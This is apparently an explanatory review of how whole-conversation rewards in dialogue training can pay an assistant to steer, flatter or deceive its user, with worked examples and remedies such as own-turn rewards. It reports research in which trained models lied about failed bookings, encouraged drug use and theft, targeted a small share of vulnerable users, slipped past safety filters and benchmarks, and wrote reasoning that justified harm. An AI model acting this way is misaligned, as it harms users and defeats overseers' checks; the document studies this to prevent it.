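# Reward designs that stop dialogue training from paying an assistant to steer its user

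## How a reward over a whole conversation can pay for changing the user

Developers train conversational assistants partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the score covers a whole conversation, a reply can earn reward through its effect on the user. If the first reply flatters, discourages or misinforms the user, they may rate the next one higher, and training then reinforces the first reply for that effect. Researchers have proposed several ways of computing the reward that aim to remove this incentive. All of them risk also removing the reward for a good lesson or a good question, whose benefits appear only in later turns.

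Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that developers still typically train on one reply at a time rather than on whole conversations. These researchers and others have been moving to longer stretches because a model that learns from single replies tends to do well in the current exchange but make the conversation as a whole worse.

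### Turns, ratings and the return

A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. Each reply receives a number, its *reward*, which in dialogue is often a rating, such as a thumbs-up from the user, a score from a second language model, or the output of a *reward model*. Developers fit a reward model to human judgements about which of two replies is better. An *episode* is the stretch of conversation over which training adds up the rewards.

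Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, write an episode of $T$ turns as a list of triples $(s_t, a_t, r_t)$: the situation the assistant faces at turn $t$, the reply it gives, and the reward that follows. The *return* from turn $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the episode, usually with a weight on the later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

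The weight $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 1$ every later rating counts in full. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the next turn's rating counts for half and the one after it for a quarter. At $\gamma = 0$ only the current reply's rating counts, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call myopic optimisation in *MONA*. Whenever $\gamma$ is above 0, the formula also credits a reply for what happens after it. Qian and colleagues include the discounted sum among their training schemes because it rewards early moves that make later success possible.

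In the counselling experiments of Baldo and colleagues, each episode began from a conversation in their dataset. The model replied as the counsellor, a second language model replied as the patient, and the two alternated for up to four counsellor replies. A reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists scored each counsellor reply given the conversation up to that point. The researchers averaged these scores, compared the average with those of other conversations from the same starting point, and used the difference as the training signal for every counsellor reply in the episode. A high score for the third reply therefore also raised the credit given to the first, whether or not the first had helped.

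The model that played the patient is a *user simulator*, a language model that takes the user's part during training and may also supply the ratings. In *COLLABLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) define a user simulator as a function from the conversation so far to a probability distribution over the user's next message. They built theirs by prompting an ordinary language model to role-play a user with an implicit goal, in the style of the user's earlier messages.

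Researchers use simulated users because human conversations are expensive to collect and hard to reproduce, but simulators don't behave exactly like people. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested one fixed assistant on τ-bench, a benchmark in which the assistant fulfils a user's request through conversation and software tools. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users and between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time when one of three leading commercial models played the user. With two small Qwen models that had only been pretrained, its success rate was 16.0 and 14.9 percentage points lower than with real users. With simulators trained for the purpose, it stayed within 10.3 points of the human figure. These results don't measure how easily a simulated user changes its mind. They are still a reason for caution, because an assistant learns whatever works on its training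 simulator, including ways of influencing the user that might fail on a person or work better.

### A user who has not said who the report is for

In a small example with invented numbers, a user asks for help with a report but does not say who will read it. The conversation lasts two turns, and the assistant's first reply can take one of three forms.

Under ANSWER, the assistant guesses who the readers are and drafts the report. The user likes getting something right away and rates the reply 0.6. The user then spends the second turn on a draft written for the wrong readers and rates that turn 0.4. Under ASK, the assistant asks a neutral question about who the report is for. The user rates this 0.3 because it delivers nothing yet, but rates the second reply 0.9 because it fits the readers. Under STEER, the assistant tells the user that a quick summary is enough. The user is a little let down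 and gives 0.4. In the second turn the assistant writes the summary, and the user, now convinced that a summary is enough, gives 1.0.

| First reply | First rating | Second rating | Return ($\gamma = 1$) | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSWER | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| ASK | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| STEER | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The last column shows the user's gain, from 0 to 1, which is not available during training. Training on the full conversation selects STEER, the reply that helps the user least.

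Suppose that in one training step, in the manner of Baldo and colleagues, the model produces each of the three conversations once. Their average ratings are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so the group mean is 0.6. ANSWER is 0.1 below the mean, so the update makes it less likely. ASK is at the mean and contributes nothing to the update. STEER is 0.1 above the mean and becomes more likely. The model doesn't need a plan for this to happen. The steering reply was rated lower than ANSWER in its own turn, but the update still reinforces it because the next turn's rating of 1.0 counts towards it.

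Discounting changes which option has the highest return, but it never makes ASK, the right option, come out ahead. The discounted returns are $0.6 + 0.4\gamma$ for ANSWER, $0.3 + 0.9\gamma$ for ASK and $0.4 + \gamma$ for STEER. ANSWER has the highest return when $\gamma$ is below one third, and STEER does when it is above. ASK never does, because STEER earns more in both turns. With other numbers, ASK could have the highest return, and training on the full conversation would then work as intended. The example shows only that the reward can favor steering, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that models trained on simulated users' ratings do learn this kind of steering.

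### The user's state as a means to reward

STEER wins because the second rating depends both on the second reply and on the condition of the person rating it. That condition is the *user state*: what the user believes, wants, feels and expects at a given point in the conversation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build it into the mathematics. They give the user a cognitive state $\theta_t$ at each step and let the reward function depend on it. A training process that collects ratings as it goes along then maximises the expected value of

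$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $H$ is the number of steps that count, also known as the horizon. The trouble is in the subscript. Since the assistant's replies affect $\theta_t$, there are two ways to raise the sum. The assistant can give replies that the present user would rate well, or it can turn the user into someone who rates its replies well.

In their example, a system chooses what to show a man called Bob, who does not want conspiracy theories. He rates the first one he sees at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. Over two steps, the ratings sum to zero. Over three or more, the system maximizes its total reward by showing him conspiracy theories at every step, although Bob would have refused this at the start.

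Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general version for a simple class of models, in which the user has two states and cannot go back from the second to the first. If the long-run average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, then every optimal policy influences the user when the horizon is long enough. Intuitively, the assistant loses reward only once to bring about the change, while the higher ratings continue.

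A causal diagram can show the same point without numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents a decision problem as variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, and marks which variable is the agent's decision and which are its rewards. In a diagram of two turns of dialogue, the first reply would have an arrow to the first rating and another to the user state at the start of the second turn. That user state would have an arrow to the user's second message, which the assistant reads before it writes its second reply, and the second reply would have an arrow to the second rating. The user state would also have an arrow directly to the second rating, because a convinced user would rate the same summary higher than an unconvinced user would.

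An agent has a *control incentive* on a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable. The diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to a reward. Everitt and colleagues analyse one decision at a time, so here the first reply is the decision and the rule for writing the second reply stays fixed. Two chains lead through the user state to the second rating, one directly and the other through the user's message and the assistant's answer to it. The longer chain matters even when the user never rates anything. In the counselling experiments, a reward model produced the scores, but its input included the patient's messages, so a reply that changed the patient's next message could still change later scores.

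The test rests on a counterfactual definition. It considers an optimal policy, one that earns the most reward, and holds everything the policy does fixed while giving the user state the value it would have had after some other first reply. If this changes the expected total reward for every optimal policy, the agent was benefiting from its control of the user. In the report example, the assistant still chooses STEER, but the user enters the second turn with the beliefs they would have had after ASK. They would no longer think a summary sufficient, and the rating of 1.0 would presumably be lost. The *cross-turn steering incentive* is the extra return an assistant can get by changing the user state in one turn so that later turns score higher.

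A chain of arrows in these diagrams shows that an incentive is possible, but whether it exists depends on the ratings. Everitt and colleagues also say that their results do not help in comparing the strength of different incentives. Their definition of an incentive leaves out side effects, so an assistant with no incentive to influence its user could still mislead them turn after turn without gaining reward from it.

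Some training setups directly reward changing the user. In one of the eight environments that Qian and colleagues built, the assistant argues against a simulated user's opinion and succeeds if the user's attitude changes. That environment rewards persuasion deliberately, whereas in the report example the designers meant to reward satisfaction, and persuasion turned out to be an easy way to produce it.

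### Flattery within a turn, and influence the user wants

Flattery can earn a high reward immediately, without the later turns that steering needs, although people often call both "manipulation". For example, an assistant might open by praising the user's choice of topic, and the pleased user might rate that reply higher. Farquhar and colleagues class this as *single-step reward hacking*, in which one undesired action gets a high reward. Their example from dialogue is sycophancy, where an assistant prefers replies that match the user's beliefs to replies that are true. They define multi-step reward hacking as needing at least two steps that are jointly necessary for the high return and individually insufficient. STEER fits that definition because the claim about summaries earns only 0.4 by itself, and the summary alone would not get 1.0 from a user who had never heard the claim.

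One way to tell flattery from steering is to ask which would still raise the reward if the conversation ended after the first reply. Flattery would, but STEER would not, because it scores 0.4 against 0.6 for ANSWER. A shorter horizon can therefore remove the reason to steer while leaving flattery as attractive as before, or even more so. Carroll and colleagues make this point with clickbait, which gets the click when only one step counts. The user's disillusion lowers later ratings, so a system with a longer horizon has reason to avoid it. A single compliment can also both flatter and steer, by raising the current rating and putting the user in a mood to rate the next reply more generously.

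Influence that the user wants is harder to distinguish from steering, because both work across turns. Wu and colleagues describe someone writing an article with an assistant. A model trained on single-turn rewards might draft a conclusion right away. A more useful reply would ask whether the conclusion should keep the engaging tone of the introduction, but the value of that question appears only in the next draft. ASK's gain likewise comes later, from information in the user's second message. STEER gains by lowering the user's standard for a good report, which ASK leaves unchanged.

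This works for questions but not for teaching. A correction or a lesson is supposed to change what the user believes, and someone who has just learned some statistics will judge the assistant's next analysis by a different standard. Carroll and colleagues count as influence any difference from how the user's state would have developed if the system had done nothing, so lessons and lies both count. They note that influence may be the main thing educational assistants and therapy chatbots provide. They also point out that the influence in the Bob example can look desirable if one changes the story but keeps the structure. If that is right, one cannot tell from the ratings or the arrows whether the influence is desirable.

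The paper proposes a strict standard: a policy is unambiguously desirable if every state the user could end up in would judge it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this standard. In the report example, the real benefits listed in the table show which policy is better, but those values are stipulated, and a developer would not have them.

### Four kinds of remedy

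An *own-turn reward* trains each reply only on the rating given for that reply, so a later rating cannot reinforce it. A *reward window* counts the results of a small, fixed number of later turns, as Wu and colleagues do when they simulate the rest of a conversation. Scoring against a *counterfactual user state* judges each reply by how the user would have reacted to it had the influence in question not changed them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops this approach with causal diagrams. *Overseer approval* replaces the user's later reactions with a judge's forecast of how useful the reply will be. This leaves no incentive to control later states, as Farquhar and colleagues prove for their method.

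## Training on simulated user ratings: the manipulation experiments of Williams and Carroll

Williams and colleagues trained language models on a simulated user's ratings. The models learned to encourage drug use, lie about failed bookings and leave out the risks of harmful choices. The researchers call this *feedback gaming*, which means getting good ratings by exploiting flaws in how the rater rates, not by serving the rater. Some of this gaming was not steering across turns, because two of the four settings lasted a single turn and had no later rating that could reward it.

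### The four settings

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already safety-trained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, generated about 128,000 opening situations, enough that training never repeated one.

| Setting | Turns | The user's situation | What the simulated user rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 1 | Wants to give in to a harmful habit or impulse | Support for giving in |
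| Political-questions | 1 | Asks for an opinion while hinting at their own | Agreement |
| Booking-assistance | 2 | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails | Replies that don't mention an error |
| Action-advice | 2 | Is undecided about a harmful choice | Replies that come after a pleasant experience with that choice |

In booking-assistance, the opening already contains the user's request and the failed attempt to book. The model should therefore admit the error in its first reply. The user cannot see the error message, and the model's instructions include this fact.

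A second language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers averaged the whole-number ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so an even split between 6 and 7 produced a score of 6.5. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated replies in three settings. Its ratings in the action-advice setting were not realistic enough, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini there instead.

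Action-advice has an extra step between the two turns. After the first reply, GPT-4o-mini estimates on a scale from 1 to 5 how likely the user is to go ahead with the harmful choice. The program converts this estimate into a probability and uses it to draw the outcome at random. The simulated user then receives a new prompt with its decision and its feelings about the experience, which the researchers made positive for users who went ahead. The rater's instructions are to rate only the latest reply, but they also describe the user as emotional and inclined to rate by feeling. A good mood can therefore raise the second rating almost regardless of what the second reply contains.

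### How the first reply earns the second rating

Training ran in rounds, and each round had the same steps:

1. The current model held one conversation from each opening in a batch, in most runs 160 openings per environment.
2. The program averaged the ratings within each conversation and ranked the conversations by that average.
3. It kept the top sixteenth as good conversations and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, and dropped the rest.
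4. Every reply in a good conversation, together with the messages before it, became a good example. Every reply in a bad conversation became a bad example.
5. The model trained on these examples for one pass, and the updated model started the next round.

The two groups represent the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that real users occasionally give. Training used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad. Many other methods need comparisons between two replies to the same message, which companies generally don't get from ordinary use of their products.

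Step 4 is where credit crosses from one turn to another. In a conversation of two turns, the score behind both labels is

$$\bar r = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{2}$$

A rating point gained in the second turn moves the first reply towards the good group as much as one gained in the first turn, so later ratings count in full in the return, as they do at $\gamma = 1$. The average also credits the second reply for the first rating, which makes training noisier but creates no incentive because the second reply cannot affect that rating.

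Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a conversation needs an average rating of 7.5 to enter the good group. Two users ask whether they can skip their medication. One gets a clear warning, rates it 6, takes the medication and rates the next reply 6. The other gets a reply without the warning, also rates it 6, skips the medication, feels great and rates the next reply 9. The first conversation averages 6, so training doesn't use it. The second averages 7.5, so both of its replies become good examples. Both users gave the first reply the same rating, but training reinforces only the one that left out the warning.

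One appendix of the paper describes a conversation's score as the sum of its ratings, and another as their average. The two give the same ranking when all conversations have the same length. In booking-assistance, however, the simulated user could leave early, so a sum would favour conversations that keep the user talking.

Unlike in the counselling runs of Baldo and colleagues, the ranking here also compares users with different problems, because each opening produces only one conversation. An ordinary reply can therefore end up in the good group because the user was easily pleased. These errors should mostly cancel out over many rounds, while a reply that reliably improves later ratings keeps its advantage.

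### What the models learned

Before training, Llama behaved well in almost every environment, with some lapses in action-advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme.

In action-advice, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and the simulated users made those choices much more often. In one conversation, an organ transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip a single dose of their anti-rejection drug. The trained model told the patient to trust their gut and that one dose surely wouldn't make a huge difference. The patient skipped the dose and came back feeling liberated, and the model congratulated them.

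In booking-assistance, the model's simplest manipulation was to lie that the booking had gone through. It also cast doubt on whether the user should book at all, or carried on as if no attempt had failed, for instance by asking for more details. In therapy-talk, it encouraged violence, drug use and theft, sometimes with practical advice. When one user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of selling medication from work, the model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. In political-questions, it learned to agree with users however extreme their views.

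The effect does not seem to depend on one model or one algorithm. Problematic behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, although the researchers tuned those runs less and regard the results as a lower bound. An earlier method, which trained only on the best conversations, produced similar behaviour more slowly and less reliably.

Some of what the models learned carried over to other settings. When Williams and colleagues tested the action-advice model on booking-assistance, which it had not been trained on, it consistently lied about bookings. Rewarding a model for steering users might therefore also make it more deceptive within a single turn, though this is one qualitative observation.

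The researchers also let a model trained on therapy-talk write out private reasoning before it replied, which it had not done during training. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. According to the notes on a user in one extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him. The model's reasoning led it to advise against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so these results do not settle whether the model intended to manipulate anyone. But the results suggest that someone checking the reasoning for signs of such intent could miss most of the harmful cases.

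### Finding the users who reward harm

In the main runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. For therapy-talk, the researchers also trained on a mixed population, in which the rating prompt made some users want support for a harmful decision and others want the chatbot to talk them out of it. The model saw notes that described the first group as gullible or dependent on the therapist and the second as independent. When only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage their harmful decisions and behaved appropriately with the rest.

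Follow-up runs with equal numbers of both kinds of user showed that the model could learn which users to encourage from cues other than gullibility. In one run, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage the users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had from notes about gullibility. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may at first make a safety-trained model more careful.

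In another run, the openings were identical, so the model could tell the users apart only by how they responded. It still learned to do so over two turns, although it made mistakes. In the conference version of the paper, Williams and colleagues report that 75% of conversations with the users who rewarded harm were harmful, compared with 20% with the others. They give the same rates for a run in which the openings differed only subtly. The second turn helped because the user's message carried information, which is also why ASK gained from later turns in the report example. An assistant that is good at working out what users need can use the same skill to work out what they will reward.

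The model learned to recognise the "gullible" users and did not need to change them. The researchers note that these users are not actually gullible in how they rate, because they consistently reward support for what they were already leaning towards.

Standard tests did not reveal that the model targeted users vulnerable to manipulation. On two sycophancy benchmarks, the original model scored 0.14 and 0.31, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored 0.13 and 0.30. Its score for toxic language fell from 0.12 to 0.10 after training.

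### Which results show steering across turns

The test for telling steering from flattery is whether a behaviour would still earn reward if the conversation ended there. The results differ across the four settings.

| Behaviour | Rewarded in its own turn | Rewarded through a later turn |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging harm (therapy-talk) | Yes | No, there is no later turn |
| Agreeing with the user (political-questions) | Yes | No, there is no later turn |
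| Lying about a booking | Yes, the user believes it | Possibly |
| Talking the user out of booking | Probably, since it avoids mentioning the error | Possibly, since no booking remains to go wrong |
| Leaving out risks (action-advice) | Possibly | Yes, by design |

Action-advice comes closest to demonstrating steering. The first reply changes what the user does and feels, that change raises the second rating, and averaging the ratings credits the first reply with the increase. But some of the pressure to leave out warnings could come from the first rating alone, because an encouraging reply may be more pleasant to read than a cautious one and, according to the rating prompt, the user hates replies that refuse to engage.

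A direct comparison would require training a second model on the same conversations, with each first reply labelled only by its own rating. If simulated users then made harmful choices less often, the difference would measure how much the second rating had contributed. Williams and colleagues do not report such a run for action-advice. They show that a model trained with a reward for steering moves users towards harmful choices, but they do not estimate how much of this effect would remain without the second turn's rating.

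The steering in these experiments is also fairly shallow. The researchers rejected the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's preferences or values. They describe their models as exploiting flaws in the ratings, though they accept that the mathematics could also be described as a change to the user's reward. In action-advice, the assistant changes one decision and the user's mood afterward. Testing an assistant that gradually shifts what a user wants, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, would take a different experiment.

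### Repairs that left the reward in place

Williams and colleagues tried two repairs. Both left the conversation's average rating as the measure of success.

The first repair the researchers tried was to mix safety training into every round. They took two public sets of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies, and used the preferred replies as good examples and the rejected ones as bad examples. Even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training material, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the repair had worked. In therapy-talk, a model trained with one of these sets scored 0.06 and 0.24 on the sycophancy tests and 0.04 on toxicity, all better than the original Llama, but it was still about as harmful to the simulated patients as a model trained without the set.

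For the other repair, GPT-4o-mini acted as a judge and removed harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried several versions:

- a general question about whether the replies were harmful;
- the same question with a long list of principles to apply;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with removal of everything above 2;
- the general question again, but with the rejected conversations used as bad examples.

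Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and it failed in two ways. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. A plausible explanation is that, among the replies the judge allowed, the slightly more encouraging ones still got better ratings, and the model extended this pattern beyond anything in its training data. In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge often missed the harm.

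The booking results matter more for reward design. Filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. In one example, a user wanted a pass for a film festival but wondered whether reading subtitles for several films would be tiring. After ordinary training on ratings, the model claimed to have found a weekend pass for $50. After training with the filter, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first, without mentioning that the booking system had failed.

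The judge had access to the failed tool call, and its instructions named hidden errors as an example of deception. Even so, a reply that takes up the user's own doubt is hard to object to, because an honest adviser might have written it. The filter blocked one way of avoiding a bad rating but did not remove the incentive to avoid one, so the model learned to do it by changing what the user wants.

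Rewarding each reply only for its own turn, instead of for the average across turns, would stop the first reply in action-advice from being rewarded for later turns. Most of the behaviours in these experiments would still be rewarded, including lies that the user believes immediately and encouragement in one-turn conversations.

### Longer conversations

Steering takes at least two turns, whereas Carroll and colleagues' result concerns long horizons. Williams and colleagues ran exploratory experiments with up to 10 turns, but training was unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with runs of 1 or 2 turns.

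Williams and Carroll attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. The method might struggle because of its labelling rule. In a ten-turn conversation, the rating of the first reply makes up a tenth of the average. The other nine ratings depend on the nine later replies as well as on anything the first reply did to the user. A first reply that slightly improves each later rating will often end up in the wrong group because of something that happened in a later turn.

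The runs therefore provide no evidence that assistants steer more in long conversations, but they aren't good evidence that long conversations are safe either, since the method may have been too weak to find steering that would have increased the reward. A better method for assigning credit to individual turns could make training more stable. It could also make steering easier to learn if it credits a reply for its effect on the user.

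### How realistic the simulated users are

The settings are artificial in ways that favour harmful behaviour. The booking tool always fails, and harmful choices in the action-advice setting consistently lead to better ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both points. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, and they say that measuring how often it happens would require experiments in real use.

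In the action-advice setting, GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely the simulated user is to make the harmful choice, and the main measure of harm is how often the simulated user makes it. The assistant may therefore have learned wording that changes GPT-4o-mini's estimate without necessarily changing a person's decision.

The researchers expect some real users to reward harmful replies, for several reasons. People like to hear that they are right. They may rate a reply before its bad effects appear, and they often cannot see what the assistant actually did. A few may reward harmful replies on purpose. The researchers add that a small minority would be enough, because the model learned to target 2% of users.

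That last argument applies only partly to steering. The 2% result comes from therapy-talk, a single-turn setting where the model could use the notes on each user as a cue. To target people in a setting like action-advice, a model would have to predict which users will enjoy a harmful choice and rate the assistant more highly because of it. According to the conference version of the paper, this would depend heavily on how predictable such experiences are and on what information the model has about the user.

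Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult with topics like these. They point instead to a user study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. That study supports the general claim that human raters can be exploited, but it did not test whether one reply changes how a person rates the next.

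The researchers also note, as a reason for caution, that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. These cases cannot show whether the training caused the behaviour, let alone whether a later rating had rewarded an earlier reply.

### Simulated ratings as rewards in 2026

Researchers have continued to train models against simulated users. In their 2026 counselling runs, Baldo and colleagues also let a later score reward an earlier reply, but the scores did not come from the simulated patient. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) say in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* that most current simulators likewise only write messages and leave the rating to another model.

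Naous and colleagues at Google Research and the Georgia Institute of Technology built simulators that both write a user's messages and rate the assistant's replies. Using about 130,000 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, they had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro infer from each user's messages what the user had thought of the assistant's previous reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. They then trained smaller models to produce these thoughts and ratings before writing the user's next message. In reinforcement learning over several turns, the ratings worked about as well as rewards from an external judge and cut the computation needed by more than half. This saving gives developers a practical reason to use the simulated user's ratings.

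These simulators are more realistic than models prompted to play the user, at least on some measures. The researchers compared the simulators' ratings with those Gemini had inferred for conversations outside the training set. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the replies in the same order, was between 0.39 and 0.45, depending on the simulator's size. For prompted models of the same sizes, it was between 0.37 and 0.42. The improvement is modest, and Gemini's ratings are themselves guesses about what the users thought.

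A simulator that matches real users in past conversations may still wrongly rate the replies of an assistant trained on its ratings. Those users were reacting to ordinary replies, but an assistant in training will produce unusual ones and keep whichever the simulator rates highly. The simulator's mistakes therefore matter most on the replies least like those in the past conversations.

More realistic simulated users can also share the weaknesses of real ones. Naous and colleagues restrict the simulated thoughts to what a user could notice or judge with the knowledge they have. This is sensible if the aim is to imitate people, but a user who cannot see that a booking failed will still be pleased to hear that it succeeded. Each rating also depends on the whole conversation so far, so adding or averaging the ratings across turns could reward steering here, as it did in action-advice.

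## Giving each turn its own reward

Averaging or adding up ratings lets a later rating reinforce an earlier reply, so the direct fix is to score each reply separately. But researchers use phrases like "turn-level reward" for two methods, and only one removes the incentive to steer the user across turns. That method, an own-turn reward, reinforces each reply using only its own score. Most *turn-level credit assignment* instead estimates how much each reply contributed to the conversation's result, including through its effect on the user.

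### The two update rules

Both methods multiply a number by a direction. Let $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives reply $a_t$ after the conversation so far, $h_t$. Let $b_t$ be a baseline, usually the average score of comparable replies. The own-turn update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t - b_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

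and the future-inclusive update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{t=1}^{T} (G_t - b_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The gradient points in the direction that makes the reply more likely, and the number in brackets sets how far to move and whether to move along the gradient or against it. The only difference between the two rules is that the return $G_t$ replaces the single reward $r_t$, so they are the same when the discount factor is zero.

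In the report example, with the three first replies sampled once each and $\gamma = 1$, the rules give these numbers:

| First reply | Own rating | Own rating minus mean | Return | Return minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSWER | 0.6 | +0.17 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| ASK | 0.3 | −0.13 | 1.2 | 0 |
| STEER | 0.4 | −0.03 | 1.4 | +0.2 |

Under the own-turn rule, ANSWER earns the highest reward. The misleading claim about summaries no longer earns anything from the second rating, so the assistant has no reason to make it. ASK also loses its second rating and comes last, behind STEER. The user's real benefit rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but ASK would have given 0.9. Wu and colleagues set out to measure this kind of loss by comparing immediate rewards with a reward window.

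Training still rewards the second reply according to its own rating. If a user already believes that a summary is enough, the summary earns 1.0 and training reinforces it. The model therefore learns to go along with a mistaken user, but it gets no reward for causing the mistake.

Better estimates of credit do not help here. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and defines the credit of an action as a difference in expected final reward:

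$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{after } a) - R(\text{after } a')\right]$$

Here $a$ is the action taken and $a'$ is a reference action. Both start from the same state and run to the end under the same conditions. With ANSWER as the reference, ASK has a credit of 0.2 and STEER has 0.4. A perfect method would rank STEER as the most valuable first reply, which is correct as measured by the ratings, because the steering did cause the higher return.

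Zhang also proves that when something hidden affected the outcome, a record of the text, the action and the result may not show even whether the action deserves positive or negative credit. In dialogue, the user's state is hidden and can affect the outcome. Suppose an assistant asks questions mostly to patient users, who rate everything generously. Questions would then look valuable in its logs even if they had no effect. A developer can restart a simulated user from the same point and try another reply, but cannot do this with a person.

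### Dividing up a result that the user cannot change

Whether future-inclusive credit rewards steering depends on what the final result measures. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, start from one score for the whole conversation and divide it among the turns. Their method, ITPO, works as follows:

1. The assistant talks with a simulated user, and a measure specific to the task gives the conversation a result $R$ between 0 and 1.
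2. A second language model, which starts as a copy of the assistant, learns to predict $R$. Its score for a turn, $S_k$, depends on how much more likely it finds the words of the reply than a fixed reference model does.
3. In the normalised version, the program turns these scores into shares that add up to one, and each turn receives its share of $R$.

The reward for turn $k$ is then

$$\tilde r_k = \frac{\exp(S_k/\eta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(S_j/\eta)}\,R$$

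A small $\eta$ gives nearly everything to the turn with the highest score, while a large one gives all turns nearly equal shares.

In two of the three training set-ups, the program compares a reply's reward only with the rewards of replies at the same turn in other conversations. A reply can still earn more by changing what happens later, because its reward $\tilde r_k$ is a share of a result $R$ that arrives only at the end. So $\tilde r_k$ is not an own-turn reward, even though the calculation includes no later rewards. If $R$ were 0.7, the average user rating in the STEER conversation, and the scoring model gave the first turn 80% of the credit, the misleading claim would earn 0.56 and the summary 0.14.

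The user doesn't have this power over the score in the tasks Wang and colleagues chose. In mathematics tutoring, the simulated student holds a complete problem but reveals it in pieces, and a judge model checks the answer. In document writing, the score measures overlap with a fixed goal document. In medical recommendation, a judge scores the diagnosis and advice for a patient with a set profile. An assistant that convinced the student to accept an easier problem would still fail the original one. This is like being able to train on the "real benefit" column in the report example, where ASK wins.

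The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. It was trained with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each conversation with others from the same starting point.

| Task and measure | Before training | Same result for every turn | Result divided by normalised ITPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, accuracy (%) | 25.81 | 29.06 | 32.50 |
| Writing, overlap with the goal (BLEU) | 24.97 | 37.35 | 44.83 |
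| Medical, diagnosis score | 25.52 | 65.12 | 69.24 |

Dividing the result among the turns at random did not produce these gains. It gave 30.00 in tutoring, 37.81 in writing and 63.15 in the medical task, so it matters which turns get the credit. Three human experts also marked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. The normalised method matched 48 of their 64 choices, while random choices would have matched about 16. In one tutoring conversation, ITPO ranked the first reply highest from the 20th training step onwards. The researchers link this to the importance of resolving ambiguity early. An own-turn reward would tend to undervalue such a reply.

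The word "tutoring" overstates what is measured, though, because an assistant that extracts the missing details and solves the problem itself gets full marks even if the student has learned nothing. The result is evidence about clarifying a vague request, not about teaching. A reward for teaching would have to test the student afterwards, which would make the score depend on the user state by design.

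A similar problem appears outside dialogue. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that search for information, and rewards each tool call for making the known correct answer more predictable to a frozen language model. Like a clarifying question, a search can look worthless at first, because it may return only links, with the decisive evidence appearing when the agent opens a page at the next step. *TRACE* therefore lets a call earn credit from the next few steps too. The correct answer is again fixed, so the agent cannot make a wrong answer count as right by persuading anyone.

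### When the turn reward is a change in the user

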